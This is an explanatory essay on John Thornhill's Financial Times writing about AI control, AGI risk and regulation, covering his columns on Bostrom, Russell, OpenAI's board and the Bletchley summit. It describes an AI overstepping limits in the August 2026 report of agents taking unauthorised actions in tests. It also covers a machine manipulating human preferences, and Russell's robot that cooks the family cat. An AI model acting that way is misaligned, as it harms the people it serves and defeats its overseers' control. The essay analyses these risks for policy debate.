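# John Thornhill's Financial Times columns on AI governance and risk

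## Who is John Thornhill, and what has he written about AI?

John Thornhill is innovation editor of the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, and writes a weekly column on technology. He also founded Sifted, an FT-backed news site about European start-ups. He has written about artificial intelligence since at least 2016. He often writes about whether people can keep control of advanced AI, who should regulate it, and how much power it gives the largest technology companies. Much of his work reports the ideas of scientists, philosophers, investors and company founders, so his own judgements can be hard to separate from theirs.

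### Career

Thornhill began covering technology after more than 25 years in general and foreign news. He joined the FT as a graduate trainee in 1988, according to *John Thornhill*, a biography from his time as deputy editor, or in 1989, according to the podcast notes in Media Focus' *John Thornhill, innovation editor, Financial Times, founder, Sifted*. He was reporting from Moscow in 1994, after the Soviet collapse, and later ran the bureau there. He was later Asia editor and Paris bureau chief, and wrote for Lex, the paper's financial commentary column. He edited the European edition from Paris for four years, and became news editor in January 2009 and deputy editor in September 2012. He has a master's degree in Soviet politics. That background may partly explain why his AI columns tend to end with institutions and who runs them rather than with the machines.

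In 2016 the FT made Thornhill its first innovation editor. The title is a little misleading, because the job was internal at first. The paper wanted him to change how it commissioned and published opinion pieces, and to bring new formats into the newsroom, Journalism.co.uk reported in *The Financial Times aims to transform its comment section under new innovation editor*. Thornhill told the site that the post would also widen the coverage. The FT's technology teams had treated technology as an industry of its own, and he wanted to look at it "on a more horizontal basis", across every field it affected.

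That autumn, Financial Times' *Introducing FT Tech Tonic* announced a podcast, starting on 2 November, in which Thornhill and FT correspondents would talk to scientists, entrepreneurs and academics about how technology changes the way people live, work and think. KPMG's *John Thornhill*, a contributor page on the accountancy firm's tax-policy site, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, both name him as the podcast's host. Slush's *John Thornhill*, a more recent biography from the Helsinki start-up conference's 2025 speaker list, doesn't mention the podcast. It lists his current roles as innovation editor and weekly columnist at the FT, and editorial director at Sifted.

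### The vocabulary

A few terms recur throughout his AI writing. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The supposed path from one to the other is an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway process in which each machine designs a better one. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in the 1960s. He said the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Thornhill (2023) started from that proviso in *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*. The *control problem*, as it is now known, is how to ensure that an AI more capable than its makers still does what they want. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent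 loss of humanity's future.

A *foundation model* is a large model that a company trains on broad data and that it or others then adapt to many tasks. Thornhill's examples in *Smarter machines risk creating dumber humans* (2022) are GPT-3, which OpenAI launched in 2020, and Google's chatbot LaMDA. He compared such models to a speedy auto-complete function, with no preferences, no memory and no sense of history or identity. He was writing in September 2022, about two and a half months before ChatGPT came out, so the comparison is best read as a description of the systems of that time.

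Thornhill does not always distinguish AGI from superintelligence. Reviewing a book in early 2021, he described AGI as the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence "across every domain", which is much closer to superintelligence. In his April 2023 column, he moves from Good's ultra-intelligent machines to AGI within two sentences. This is common in journalism and mostly harmless, but it matters for forecasts. The same column relays the view that AGI by 2030 is no longer an "absolutely crazy" idea, and that forecast means something different depending on whether AGI matches people or far surpasses them.

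### Whose view is it?

Thornhill's signed columns are the best evidence of his opinions, but they mostly report what other people say. In his September 2022 column, he asks how closely society should control foundation models and reports a proposal by Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, that AI models go through randomised controlled trials before release, as pharmaceutical drugs do. He attributes the proposal to her and does not call for such trials himself. The comparison between fake information and counterfeit money, which leads up to the proposal, is also hers.

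Nearly everyone else in the column has a similar role. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior researcher at Google, says LaMDA is "bullshitting". Kunle Olukotun, a Stanford professor who co-founded the AI start-up SambaNova, argues that the technology has commercial promise, as does an executive at OTP, a Hungarian bank that works with SambaNova. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centred AI wants an expert review board to agree on norms and access rules before companies release their models. Rob Reich, also of Stanford, describes a race between "disruption and democracy".

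Thornhill gives his own view in two places. Near the start, he warns that smarter machines may only make dumber humans. At the end, he picks up Reich's image of a race and writes that until there is effective collective governance of foundation models, "it is far from clear that democracy will win". He supports collective governance but is pessimistic about progress towards it. He treats both Véliz's trials and Stanford's board with respect as ways to achieve it, but endorses neither.

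Some sentences also can't be confidently attributed to either Thornhill or his sources. Directly after quoting Véliz, Thornhill writes that foundation models can threaten privacy and flood the internet with fake information, without attributing this to her. He may be paraphrasing her or agreeing with her. Two sentences on democracy and institutional design, between the Stanford proposal and Reich's phrase, are similarly ambiguous. The sensible reading is that he finds these points plausible enough to state in his own voice, but he doesn't argue for them.

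Thornhill summarises other people's proposals and often gives his own verdict in a single evaluative word. In the April 2023 column, he reports a call for air strikes on rogue data centres and then refers to "hyperventilating talk", which puts some distance between him and the speaker. He calls the investor Ian Hogarth's proposal for an international agency to research AGI "a smart idea", but doubts that anyone could set it up quickly.

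Interviews reveal less about Thornhill's own views. In 2016 he interviewed Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and he has devoted a column to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who works on the control problem. His choice of subjects shows that he thinks their worries deserve FT readers' time, and his questions may show which parts trouble him, but the answers are theirs. Guests on Tech Tonic also give their own views. Similarly, when Thornhill builds a column on a single piece of research, the findings are the researchers', though he decides to draw a wider lesson from them. Bangor University's record of his *We are the gremlins in the AI machine* (2025), for example, describes it as an article about a paper by Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues.

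When Thornhill is the guest, the views are his, but the publicity is the host's. The podcast Keen On promises that in *Episode 1925*, an interview with him, he will separate truth from fiction in "today's AI hysteria", but "hysteria" may not be his word. The notes from Media Focus are more useful, though they are still a producer's paraphrase. They report his concern that deepfakes and AI make it almost impossible to tell truth from lies, and add that he ultimately sees an opportunity for consumers in this.

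*Genius Makers, by Cade Metz*, a review on the FT's Chinese-language site, FT中文网, mostly retells Metz's history of the researchers behind neural networks, the brain-inspired programs that underlie modern AI. Thornhill found the book by Metz, a New York Times reporter, colourful, readable and thoroughly researched, but complained that it hardly explored the most contentious issues in the depth they deserved. Metz recorded that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru had counted six black attendees among 5,500 at one conference, but in Thornhill's view he did not spell out the consequences of so narrow a profession. Thornhill also thought Metz did not press the leading researchers on the limitations of their models, the energy those models consume, or their stated ambition to build AGI.

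Thornhill drew up that list himself in early 2021. It includes present harms, which mainly concern what people now call the AI ethics camp, and the pursuit of AGI, which mainly concerns the AI safety camp, the people who worry about losing control of advanced systems. He wanted Metz to challenge the researchers on both. He writes that the ambition to build AGI "scares the wits out of many observers", but does not say whether he is one of them.

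Lewis (2017), in *The True Face of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for business readers, quotes fragments of a Thornhill column about Sophia, a robot with a lifelike human face. According to Lewis, Thornhill thought people should see such machines as nothing more than "technological tools or digital slaves", and thought the "cutesy human stuff" amounted to false advertising. Thornhill may well have believed this, but the computer scientist Joanna Bryson had made a similar case in her well-known 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*, and he could easily have been relaying her argument or one like it. The fragments don't show whether he attributed the view to someone else, so they are weak evidence that he held any firm view about the status of machines.

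### Sifted

Thornhill's position at Sifted gives him a stake in the world he writes about. According to Media Focus, he set up the site as an antidote to Silicon Valley culture. It depends on European founders and investors as both readers and subjects. The FT has been open about the connection, and the tagline on the April 2023 column introduces him as Sifted's founder. He has also run FT discussion forums that hold monthly events for senior executives, so he meets the people regulation would affect more often than most advocates of regulation do.

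A champion of small European companies may go easy on start-ups and has good reason to dislike heavy compliance costs, which large firms absorb more easily. He has equally good reason to want governments to restrain the American giants. The Sifted columns listed in *John Thornhill*, an entry in Prowly's media database, suggest that he has at least some of this second concern. "Big Tech is eating the AI industry's seedcorn" discusses the reverse acquihire, a deal in which a large company hires a start-up's key people without buying the start-up itself. He warns that such deals often leave the investors and junior staff in the lurch. The introduction to another column, on what sword fighting can teach about AI regulation, ranks agreement on such regulation among the world's biggest and hardest policy challenges, which an opponent of regulation would be unlikely to do.

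The September 2022 column is a fair test, since its commercial optimism comes from a start-up's co-founder and one of the start-up's clients. SambaNova evidently liked the column enough to post a copy on its website, but Thornhill still ended on the need for collective governance. One column cannot rule out the subtler possibility that the people he meets most often influence which questions he asks. That influence would most likely show in how his proposals for small developers differ from those for Google or OpenAI.

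### The main pieces in order

- **2016:** interview with Nick Bostrom on whether people can control advanced AI.
- **November 2016:** launch of Tech Tonic, with Thornhill as host.
- **By July 2017:** FT column on the robot Sophia and the line between humans and machines, which Lewis quotes.
- **30 October 2018:** "Data as a commodity", an article for KPMG on letting data companies pay part of their tax in data; about the power of technology firms more than about AI.
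- **Early 2021:** FT review of Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*.
- **15 September 2022:** "Smarter machines risk creating dumber humans", FT column on the control of foundation models.
- **20 April 2023:** "Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age", FT column on AGI and the quarrel between the safety and ethics camps.
- **26 June 2025:** "We are the gremlins in the AI machine", FT article on the paper by Bean, Payne and colleagues.
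- **Undated, in Sifted:** columns on AI regulation, on Big Tech's raids on AI start-ups, and on whether Europe can compete with smaller models.

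## How seriously does he take the risk of losing control of AI?

Thornhill takes the risk seriously enough to want governments involved in the pursuit of AGI, but he doesn't say in any of his main pieces on the subject how likely he thinks a loss of control is. In 2016 and 2019 he mostly reported the arguments of two academics, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. In April 2023 he made his own case, which rests more on his distrust of companies than on any theory about machines.

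### Bostrom's case for starting early

*Artificial intelligence* (2016) is Thornhill's interview with Bostrom, who then ran the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. A dozen or so mathematicians, philosophers, computer scientists and engineers there studied threats to human survival, and a runaway superintelligence was at the top of their list. Bostrom told Thornhill that wars and plagues had done great damage but had never permanently destroyed humanity's future. An event that did so would mean the loss of all future generations, so he thought that preventing even an unlikely one would do more good than curing cancer. He also said it would be a tragedy if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

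Bostrom complained of critics who felt no need to work on the control problem, some because they thought it would prove easy or never come up, and others because they thought it was hopeless. He thought it was difficult but soluble, provided that enough mathematical talent got started early. He wanted to avoid reaching the brink of human-level AI and discovering that it was too late. He added that some of his proposals made sense whether the risk was 1 per cent or 80 per cent.

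That is true of cheap precautions and doubtful for expensive ones. A precaution is worth taking if the reduction in the probability of disaster, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the precaution's cost. Suppose a research programme would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 80 per cent, the programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points. If the risk is 1 per cent, it lowers the chance by 0.1 points, which is still more than enough to justify paying a few dozen researchers when everyone's life is at stake. It is much less clear that a 0.1-point reduction would justify shutting down a large industry and losing the cures and wealth it would have produced. Bostrom's advice is consistent with this, since he thought it premature for governments to regulate AI in general but saw a use for rules on self-driving cars, data privacy and surveillance.

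Thornhill also found a sceptic, an Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom and didn't want to criticise him publicly. The academic would not have put runaway superintelligence among the ten greatest existential threats, and called it "a second half of the 21st century problem". This objection is about priorities, and Bostrom's point about 1 and 80 per cent doesn't address it, because a researcher who spends a career on AI can't also spend it on pandemics. Thornhill doesn't develop the objection, and turns immediately to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who shared Bostrom's fears but were not AI researchers.

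On timing, he repeats a story from Russell. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard worked out in principle how to do it. The story is a good reason to distrust experts who say a technology will never arrive, but it doesn't give us reason to believe those who say it will arrive soon.

Thornhill's own opinion is hard to find in the piece. He calls Bostrom's book startling and controversial, and he thinks getting machines to obey anything like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would be "a phenomenal challenge". He comes closest to taking a side when he discusses AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten a champion Go player about eight years earlier than predicted. He thought this suggested AI was advancing faster than people had expected.

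### Russell and the robot that cooks the cat

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave Thornhill a more concrete account of how control might fail. The NZ Herald reprinted the column, which almost certainly dates from late 2019, since Thornhill calls *Human Compatible*, published that October, Russell's latest book.

Russell imagines a robot looking after your children. You are running late and ask it to make dinner. It finds the fridge empty, calculates the nutritional value of the cat, and cooks it. The robot is working as designed, but nobody thought to include the cat's life in its fixed objective, so it treats the cat only as food. Russell calls this way of building AI, in which people specify a goal and the machine pursues it, the standard model. A more capable machine will find more ways of reaching the goal at the expense of something its makers forgot to mention.

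Russell's remedy is a machine that does not assume it knows the goal. It would try to satisfy human preferences, treat its understanding of them as provisional, and check with people from time to time, so it would ask about the cat. He hopes such systems could be "provably beneficial".

David Leslie, who reviewed the book for *Nature* in *Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019), struggled to see any intelligence in machines like this one. He has a point about the example, because any system clever enough to run a household would know that families don't eat their pets. But Russell's argument is about the machine's goals, and a machine can know what people want without having it as a goal, just as a con man usually knows what his victims want without trying to give it to them.

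Thornhill's own doubts begin with whose preferences the machine should serve. He asks who decides, how to weigh the old against the young and the unborn, and what happens if people choose badly, like King Midas, and then change their minds. He also cites wireheading, the artificial stimulation of the brain, as a sign that outsiders can manipulate what people want. Such manipulation is a more serious problem for Russell's design than Thornhill makes it sound. A machine that aims to satisfy preferences could succeed by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy, and checking in with people doesn't protect them if the machine has already influenced their answers.

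Thornhill observes that governments and markets are also supposed to serve people's preferences, and he reports Russell's view that shareholder capitalism does this badly because it gives companies the wrong objective. Russell suggests thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system that people set up to maximise profit, and that has since "outwitted the rest of the human race". Thornhill then draws a comparison with carbon taxes, which make companies pay for damage they would otherwise ignore. He writes that programmers will likewise have to design AI that reflects a range of society's preferences. The comparison is a bit shaky, because a carbon tax works through a government's power to make companies pay. Nobody would have that kind of power over a superintelligence, so its makers would need to get the objective right beforehand.

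Thornhill ends by declaring AI "too important to be left solely to the computer scientists". That is fair given the questions he has raised, since whose preferences count is a matter for philosophy and politics. He mentions Russell's plan for a Berkeley course with input from philosophers and economists, but this is a modest remedy for a problem he has just said could end in extinction. He doesn't yet ask for laws or regulators.

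### The argument of April 2023

By April 2023 OpenAI had released GPT-4, and Thornhill was ready to ask for more. His argument in *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age* comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine that can design better machines is safe only if it is docile enough for people to control.
2. It is no longer absurd to think that someone might build AGI by 2030.
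3. The people building AI admit that humanity could lose control of it.
4. Private companies in pursuit of profit will not protect society's interests on their own.

*Conclusion:* keeping such machines docile is a job for public governance, and will be "the governance challenge of our age".

Only the premise about profit is clearly Thornhill's own. I. J. Good supplied the docility condition. The date of 2030 seems to come from the unnamed founder of a leading AI company, who thought Good's machines might still be a few conceptual breakthroughs away. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made the admission when he told CBS News that the downside was humanity "at some point" losing control of the technology it was developing.

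The premise about timing has held up well. In 2016 Thornhill quoted the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026), the historian Timothy Garton Ash found experts in Silicon Valley who expected AI to take off within a couple of years. Many academics had been slower to accept that AI might advance so quickly. In a 2025 survey cited in The Irish Times' *Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work* (2025), 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that current approaches were unlikely to produce AGI.

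Pichai's admission is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company may gain from saying its product might be dangerous, even though it seems to be speaking against its own interest. The research institute founded by Timnit Gebru dismisses talk of existentially dangerous AI as "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. The science writer Philip Ball was still making a similar charge in autumn 2026, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. If they are right, a chief executive's warning is little evidence of the danger. The danger could still be real, though, since Russell and Bostrom had nothing to sell. Thornhill had better witnesses available than Pichai, including the AI researchers among the more than 27,000 people who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to work on the most advanced models. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a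 non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

Thornhill doesn't argue for the premise about profit; he simply calls it "madness" to believe that private companies alone will safeguard society. John Tasioulas, the director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, singled out that sentence when he recommended *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age* on Twitter, but he was not a neutral reader, because the column quotes him.

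Thornhill could have drawn better support from Ian Hogarth, the investor whose proposals he takes up. Hogarth had given figures on the companies' priorities that month in an FT essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). In 2021 DeepMind had assigned about 2 per cent of its staff to alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match people's, and OpenAI about 7 per cent. Hogarth also wrote that many people at the leading labs privately admitted they had no way of slowing down together. This suggests the problem is competition more than greed, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

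Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion. The failure of companies doesn't show that governments would do better, and Hogarth himself said that nation states were part of the race. No law can make a machine docile either, because docility has to be engineered. Governments can at most give the people working on it more time and money, and perhaps force companies to use the results. Thornhill probably means something like this, but he never says so.

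### Does the argument need a probability?

Thornhill gives policymakers separate advice on present harms and on AGI. For present harms, he wants every regulator to work out how AI might affect its own field, enforce existing law on human rights, privacy, data and competition, and consider whether that law needs updating. For AGI, he thinks "we should be debating more radical approaches", and he takes two examples from Hogarth. Legislators could question the heads of AI labs under oath about safety, and governments could set up an international agency for AGI research, which he called a smart idea, modelled on Cern, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

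He gives no probability, and writes that private companies can't be the only guardians of the pursuit of AGI "however remote" the possibility. Hogarth wanted legislators to hold hearings and ask the labs for their timelines, a complete record of the security problems they had found in testing, and evidence that they understood their own systems, with independent experts to cross-examine them. Hearings would take little effort, so even Bostrom's 1 per cent risk would justify them, and the answers might give everyone a better idea of the real probability.

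Thornhill writes that a Cern for AGI would "nullify" the dangerous race between private companies, but on its own, a new public laboratory would just be one more competitor. To end the race, governments would have to close the private labs or absorb them, and Hogarth was open about this. He supported a plan to turn the companies into a Cern-like organisation, including Anthropic, in which he held a small stake. In a thought experiment he called the Island, experts try to build "God-like" AI inside a sealed, highly secure facility. All other attempts to build it are illegal, and the experts can sell a system outside only once it is provably safe.

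Thornhill leaves out the prohibition, the part with the greatest drawbacks. A possibility "however remote" can't justify it, just as Bostrom's 1 per cent could justify a research programme but probably not closing an industry. To defend the agency as a way to end the race, Thornhill would need to argue that the risk is high enough to outweigh the benefits people would lose and the danger of concentrating so much power in one institution. He would also need to say how governments should enforce the ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose call for air strikes on data centres Thornhill found "hyperventilating", also wanted strict monitoring of advanced chips. Air strikes are extreme, but monitoring chips is a fairly obvious way to enforce a rule against private AGI, and Thornhill suggests no alternative.

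### The quarrel between the safety and ethics camps

Gebru and three other researchers, Margaret Mitchell, Angelina McMillan-Major and Emily Bender, had warned for years that large models could concentrate corporate power, worsen inequality and pollute public information. In their reply to the open letter, they argued that visions of an AI utopia or apocalypse were a dangerous distraction from the exploitative practices of the companies building the technology. Thornhill pities the policymaker who has to respond to both camps, and his short answer is to take both seriously.

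This answers only part of their objection. His two tracks deal fairly well with the concern that present harms matter, since regulators would act on those harms now while AGI got only a debate. But they also claim that the debate itself does damage by taking up attention that legislators would otherwise give to present harms. Thornhill offers no evidence for or against this empirical claim. Hogarth answered that companies spending billions of dollars could afford to tackle present and future harms together. The companies may have enough money for both, but legislators' time is scarcer. The column is itself a small piece of evidence for Gebru's side, since it gives present harms a single sentence of advice and gives AGI the headline, the opening and the conclusion. Thornhill's list of laws to enforce also omits labour law, although preventing exploitative labour practices was one of the main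 things Gebru's institute wanted from regulation.

Tasioulas is more reassuring. He regrets the hostility between the camps but thinks they are mostly arguing about different things. He says the safety camp sees the problem in the technology and wants a technical solution, while the ethics camp looks at AI in its social and economic setting. Thornhill reports this without objection, but it is a poor description of the safety camp in his own column. A moratorium, controls on chips, hearings under oath and an international agency are all political measures. Russell, too, had compared a misaligned AI to a corporation with a bad objective.

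The two camps also flatly disagree about whether AGI is a realistic prospect, whether the companies' warnings are sincere, and whether legislators should spend time on extinction at all. Separating present harms from future ones doesn't settle these questions.

Oddly, they may agree most about what to build. Hogarth quotes Gebru as saying that trying to build AGI is "an inherently unsafe practice" and that developers should make well-scoped systems instead, and he adds that many alignment researchers had been arguing much the same. This is awkward for Thornhill because the proposal he praises would put public money into pursuing AGI, and he doesn't consider the simpler option of asking companies not to pursue it.

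### Has he changed his mind since?

Nothing in his later signed work shows a clear change of view. In autumn 2023 he and his FT colleague Madhumita Murgia presented a five-part series of the podcast Tech Tonic on superintelligence. The trailer, *Coming soon* (2023), raised the question of whether such AI would bring existential risk or a new renaissance, and whether building conscious machines would be ethical. For the first episode of the Financial Times' *Superintelligent AI* (2023), they interviewed Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of generative AI, who were both worried, and Yann LeCun of Meta, who was not. Thornhill had called Yudkowsky's talk hyperventilating less than seven months earlier, but interviewing him did not mean endorsing his views.

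The second episode was about why companies were building machines they feared. The Financial Times listed Bender, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety among the guests. In the fourth episode, Thornhill and Murgia looked at the Extropians, a group of futurists from the early 1990s whose ideas influenced the pursuit of human-level AI. Although they belong to different camps, Gebru and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, both told the Financial Times why the group worried them.

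By October 2025 Thornhill was writing about AGI as a problem for investors. In *AI’s double bubble trouble* (2025), he reports a thought experiment by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who suggested that a company that achieved AGI and then superintelligence would probably be worth more than any other in history. Thornhill is less sure about current valuations, and asks whether OpenAI, which was on course to burn $8.5bn that year, could be worth $500bn unless it reached AGI. He doesn't mention loss of control, though a column about share prices doesn't particularly need to.

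Thornhill quotes the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who called AGI "a meaningless thing", but doesn't say whether he agrees. If Wolfram is right, the 2023 premise that someone might build AGI by 2030 has no clear meaning either. The argument could still hold without the term, because Good's condition applies to any machine that can design a better one.

In 2026 he returned to Tech Tonic, this time as a guest, for an episode titled "Are Anthropic really the good guys?" Anthropic presents itself as more safety-conscious than OpenAI while selling increasingly powerful models, and the episode was about whether it could win the AI race and still make that claim.

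## Who does he think should set the rules for AI?

Thornhill wants public institutions to set the rules, ideally with several countries acting together, because he doesn't trust AI companies to restrain themselves. He is vaguer about which institutions should do this and with what powers. Between 2018 and 2023 he wrote about a tax, a company board, an expert review panel, a presidential order and an international summit. He saw some good in all of them and rarely chose between them.

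### Paying tax in data

In his October 2018 article for KPMG, Thornhill argued for letting technology companies pay part of their tax in data instead of money. He expected data companies to become ever richer and more powerful, and thought the newest ones were particularly hard to tax. He argued that if governments designed the scheme well, it could improve public services and stimulate a new wave of innovation. Presumably the innovation would come from start-ups and researchers, who could use information that the large companies had kept to themselves.

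One attraction is that data is harder to hide than profit. A multinational can often book its profits in whichever country taxes them least, but its records of what people in Britain search for and buy are plainly about Britain.

Pricing the data is much harder. Suppose a company owes £100mn in tax and offers a dataset in place of £20mn of it. If the company has never sold the data, there is no market price to check the offer against, and the company has every reason to exaggerate. It also keeps a copy, so it gives up only exclusive use. If the company can choose between data and cash, it will hand over data only when exclusive use is worth less to it than the tax it saves, so governments will end up with the least valuable datasets. To get the valuable ones, a government would have to choose the data itself and make the transfer compulsory.

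The scheme also assumes that people will accept the state holding information they gave to a company. Removing names helps, but it can make the data less useful, and people are easier to identify from more detailed records. A government that takes taxes in data would also have a reason to want companies to collect more. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in meeting Thornhill's condition that governments design the tax well.

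### OpenAI's boardroom

OpenAI tried to build restraint into its own structure. Its founders promised in 2015 to put safety ahead of profit, but soon found that they needed huge amounts of money to attract the best researchers and train the biggest models. They set up a business arm with capped profits that outsiders could invest in, overseen by a not-for-profit board responsible for the safe development of AI. In November 2023 the four independent directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for misleading them. Staff and investors protested, and by the following Tuesday Altman was back and three directors had quit.

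The Financial Times column on the affair is almost certainly Thornhill's, because it describes its writer as the founder of Sifted, like his April 2023 column. Microsoft had invested $13bn in OpenAI and wanted it to change its structure. Thornhill thought it would be "a tragic mistake" to stop trying to hold the leaders of the most important AI companies to account for the effects of their technology. He made an argument that was missing from his April column, that American corporate history had repeatedly shown the dangers of overly powerful chief executives and compliant boards, and that even a well-intentioned boss might cut corners for the glory of building human-level AI first.

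His account of the crisis also shows why the board failed. Helen Toner, one of the directors, had reportedly told executives that the board's duty was to ensure that AI benefited all of humanity, even if that meant destroying the company. But many employees hoped to sell shares at close to the $86bn valuation OpenAI had before the crisis, and investors had billions at stake. The board used its legal power to fire Altman, but Thornhill wrote that OpenAI's "kill switch" appeared to have fused. The board could not run the company without the people who wanted him back.

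It's odd, then, that he ended by asking whether the new board was up to the job. He had just noted that its members, who included a former US Treasury secretary and a former chief executive of Salesforce, looked better suited to traditional fiduciary duties. An entrepreneur close to OpenAI had also told him that a board of "normal tech people" probably wouldn't take safety seriously. If the old directors couldn't enforce their decision, new ones with the same employees and investors would face the same problem, however much they cared about safety. Thornhill may have thought a weak internal check was better than none.

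### Checks before release

In his September 2022 column, Thornhill considered outside checks on foundation models and described a split among the companies and groups that build them. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave access only to users they knew, while Meta and the research group EleutherAI shared their models more widely. Wider access lets outside experts find flaws and bias, but it also makes the models easier for unscrupulous people to use.

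Thornhill doesn't say which side he favours. One argument for starting with restricted access is that a company can open up a model later but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The drawback is that the company then decides which outsiders count as experts, and may prefer those who are friendly to it.

Carissa Véliz compares fake information to counterfeit money. She told Thornhill that people can trust money as long as there isn't too much counterfeit about, but the system breaks down if there is more fake money than real. On this view, a little fake information is tolerable, but too much is dangerous. The comparison is less helpful on what to do about it, because central banks protect a currency by being the only ones allowed to issue it, and nobody in the column wants a government to have that kind of control over information.

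In the drug-style trials that Véliz proposed, researchers would randomly assign people to use a model or go without it, then compare the results. This could work for harms to individual users, such as worse decisions by people who get medical or financial advice from a chatbot. It wouldn't work for the harm in her own comparison. If a model floods the internet with fake information, people in the control group read it too, so comparing the groups would miss most of the damage. The fake information may also come from many models, none of which would fail a trial by itself.

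Stanford's proposed review board would be weaker than a drug regulator, which can keep a product off the market. The board's norms and access rules would bind only the developers who accepted them. Thornhill calls for "effective collective governance" but doesn't say whether a board that companies could ignore would qualify.

The column describes models as speedy auto-complete, which is now badly out of date. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. In August 2026 British government testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the lab, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The harms in the 2022 column come from what a model writes and what people do with it. Restricting access to trusted users does little about an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the user may have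 done nothing wrong. Testing before release matters more for agents than for the chatbots Thornhill described.

### The Bletchley summit

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Thornhill wrote in his column that the government had done a "remarkable job" of bringing together political leaders and many of the world's top researchers. American and Chinese officials shared a stage. He thought the summit had certainly achieved its main goal of starting a global conversation about frontier models, the most advanced systems of the day.

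Thornhill called the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed at the Bletchley Park summit, "worthy but toothless". MoneyWeek's *The jury's out on the AI summit at Bletchley Park* quoted the phrase as his verdict on the whole summit, which is harsher than what he wrote.

Thornhill expected much more from the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed that Monday. It involved more than 25 government agencies and dealt with present harms such as discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. He considered it the most comprehensive attempt so far to regulate the largest AI companies. MoneyWeek reported that it required companies whose models could threaten US national security to tell the government how they were keeping those models safe.

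That prediction has not held up, because Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Thornhill had warned that partisan division would make it hard to turn the order into legislation, but he still ranked it far above anything agreed at Bletchley. The summit's longest-lasting result was probably the British testing body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Thornhill mentions the plan for such institutes only briefly, as a new check on companies that were otherwise restrained by little more than their own codes of ethics.

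He was more perceptive about American power. The column opens with a speech by Kamala Harris, then vice-president, who said that American companies led the world in AI and that only America could build a global consensus on it. Thornhill took this to mean that America would remain the dominant technological power and write its own rules. In support, he noted that American institutions had produced more than 70 per cent of the most cited AI research papers of the previous three years, and that Google, Meta and Microsoft were together worth $5tn, more than double the value of the 100 largest companies listed in Britain.

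He ends the column with an agenda for the next summit. He writes that the biggest question left over from Bletchley was whether profit-seeking companies should be the ones pursuing AGI, and he again mentions the idea of an international agency like Cern. He quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who told the BBC that AI was too important for Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things, and that developers should follow the scientific method.

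This is a reasonable question to put to governments, but the start of the column suggests how Washington would answer. Harris had just presented American AI companies as a national strength, and the agency couldn't replace the private race without Washington's agreement. Thornhill doesn't say what other countries could offer in return. Citing Hassabis is also slightly awkward, since Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. He was criticising how companies work, and a company could adopt the scientific method without giving up its profits.

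### LeCun's objection

The strongest objection to all this came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who told the Financial Times in October 2023 that premature regulation would strengthen the big technology companies and stifle competition. He said companies that asked for rules wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The FT recorded the interview for the Tech Tonic series that Thornhill presented with Madhumita Murgia, so he may well have asked the questions. Thornhill doesn't answer LeCun in his Bletchley column the following month.

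LeCun is right that a fixed cost falls hardest on small companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft took in almost $600bn between them in 2022. If a safety licence cost $10mn, each of them would take in that much in about half an hour on average, while a young start-up might have to spend everything it had raised. Thornhill's 2022 call for collective governance covers foundation models of every size, although he founded a site about start-ups and might have been expected to worry about the burden on them.

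Governments could solve much of this by applying the rules only to the most powerful models. Any company that can afford to train one can probably afford to have it tested. According to MoneyWeek, technology firms mostly wanted rules limited to frontier AI and to particular uses. That preference doesn't make them look less self-interested, but such limits would exempt most start-ups.

Openness is a harder problem. LeCun argued that open models let more people build AI and compete with the largest companies, much as the early internet had flourished because it was open and decentralised. Requiring developers to control who uses a model would prevent open release by developers of any size. Meta had an interest in LeCun's argument because it was promoting its own LLaMA models as an open alternative to OpenAI's, but he could still be right about the effect on competition. Critics replied that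 open release could put powerful tools for cyber warfare and bioterrorism in the wrong hands. Thornhill had described this tension in 2022 but left it unresolved, so he has no ready answer to LeCun.

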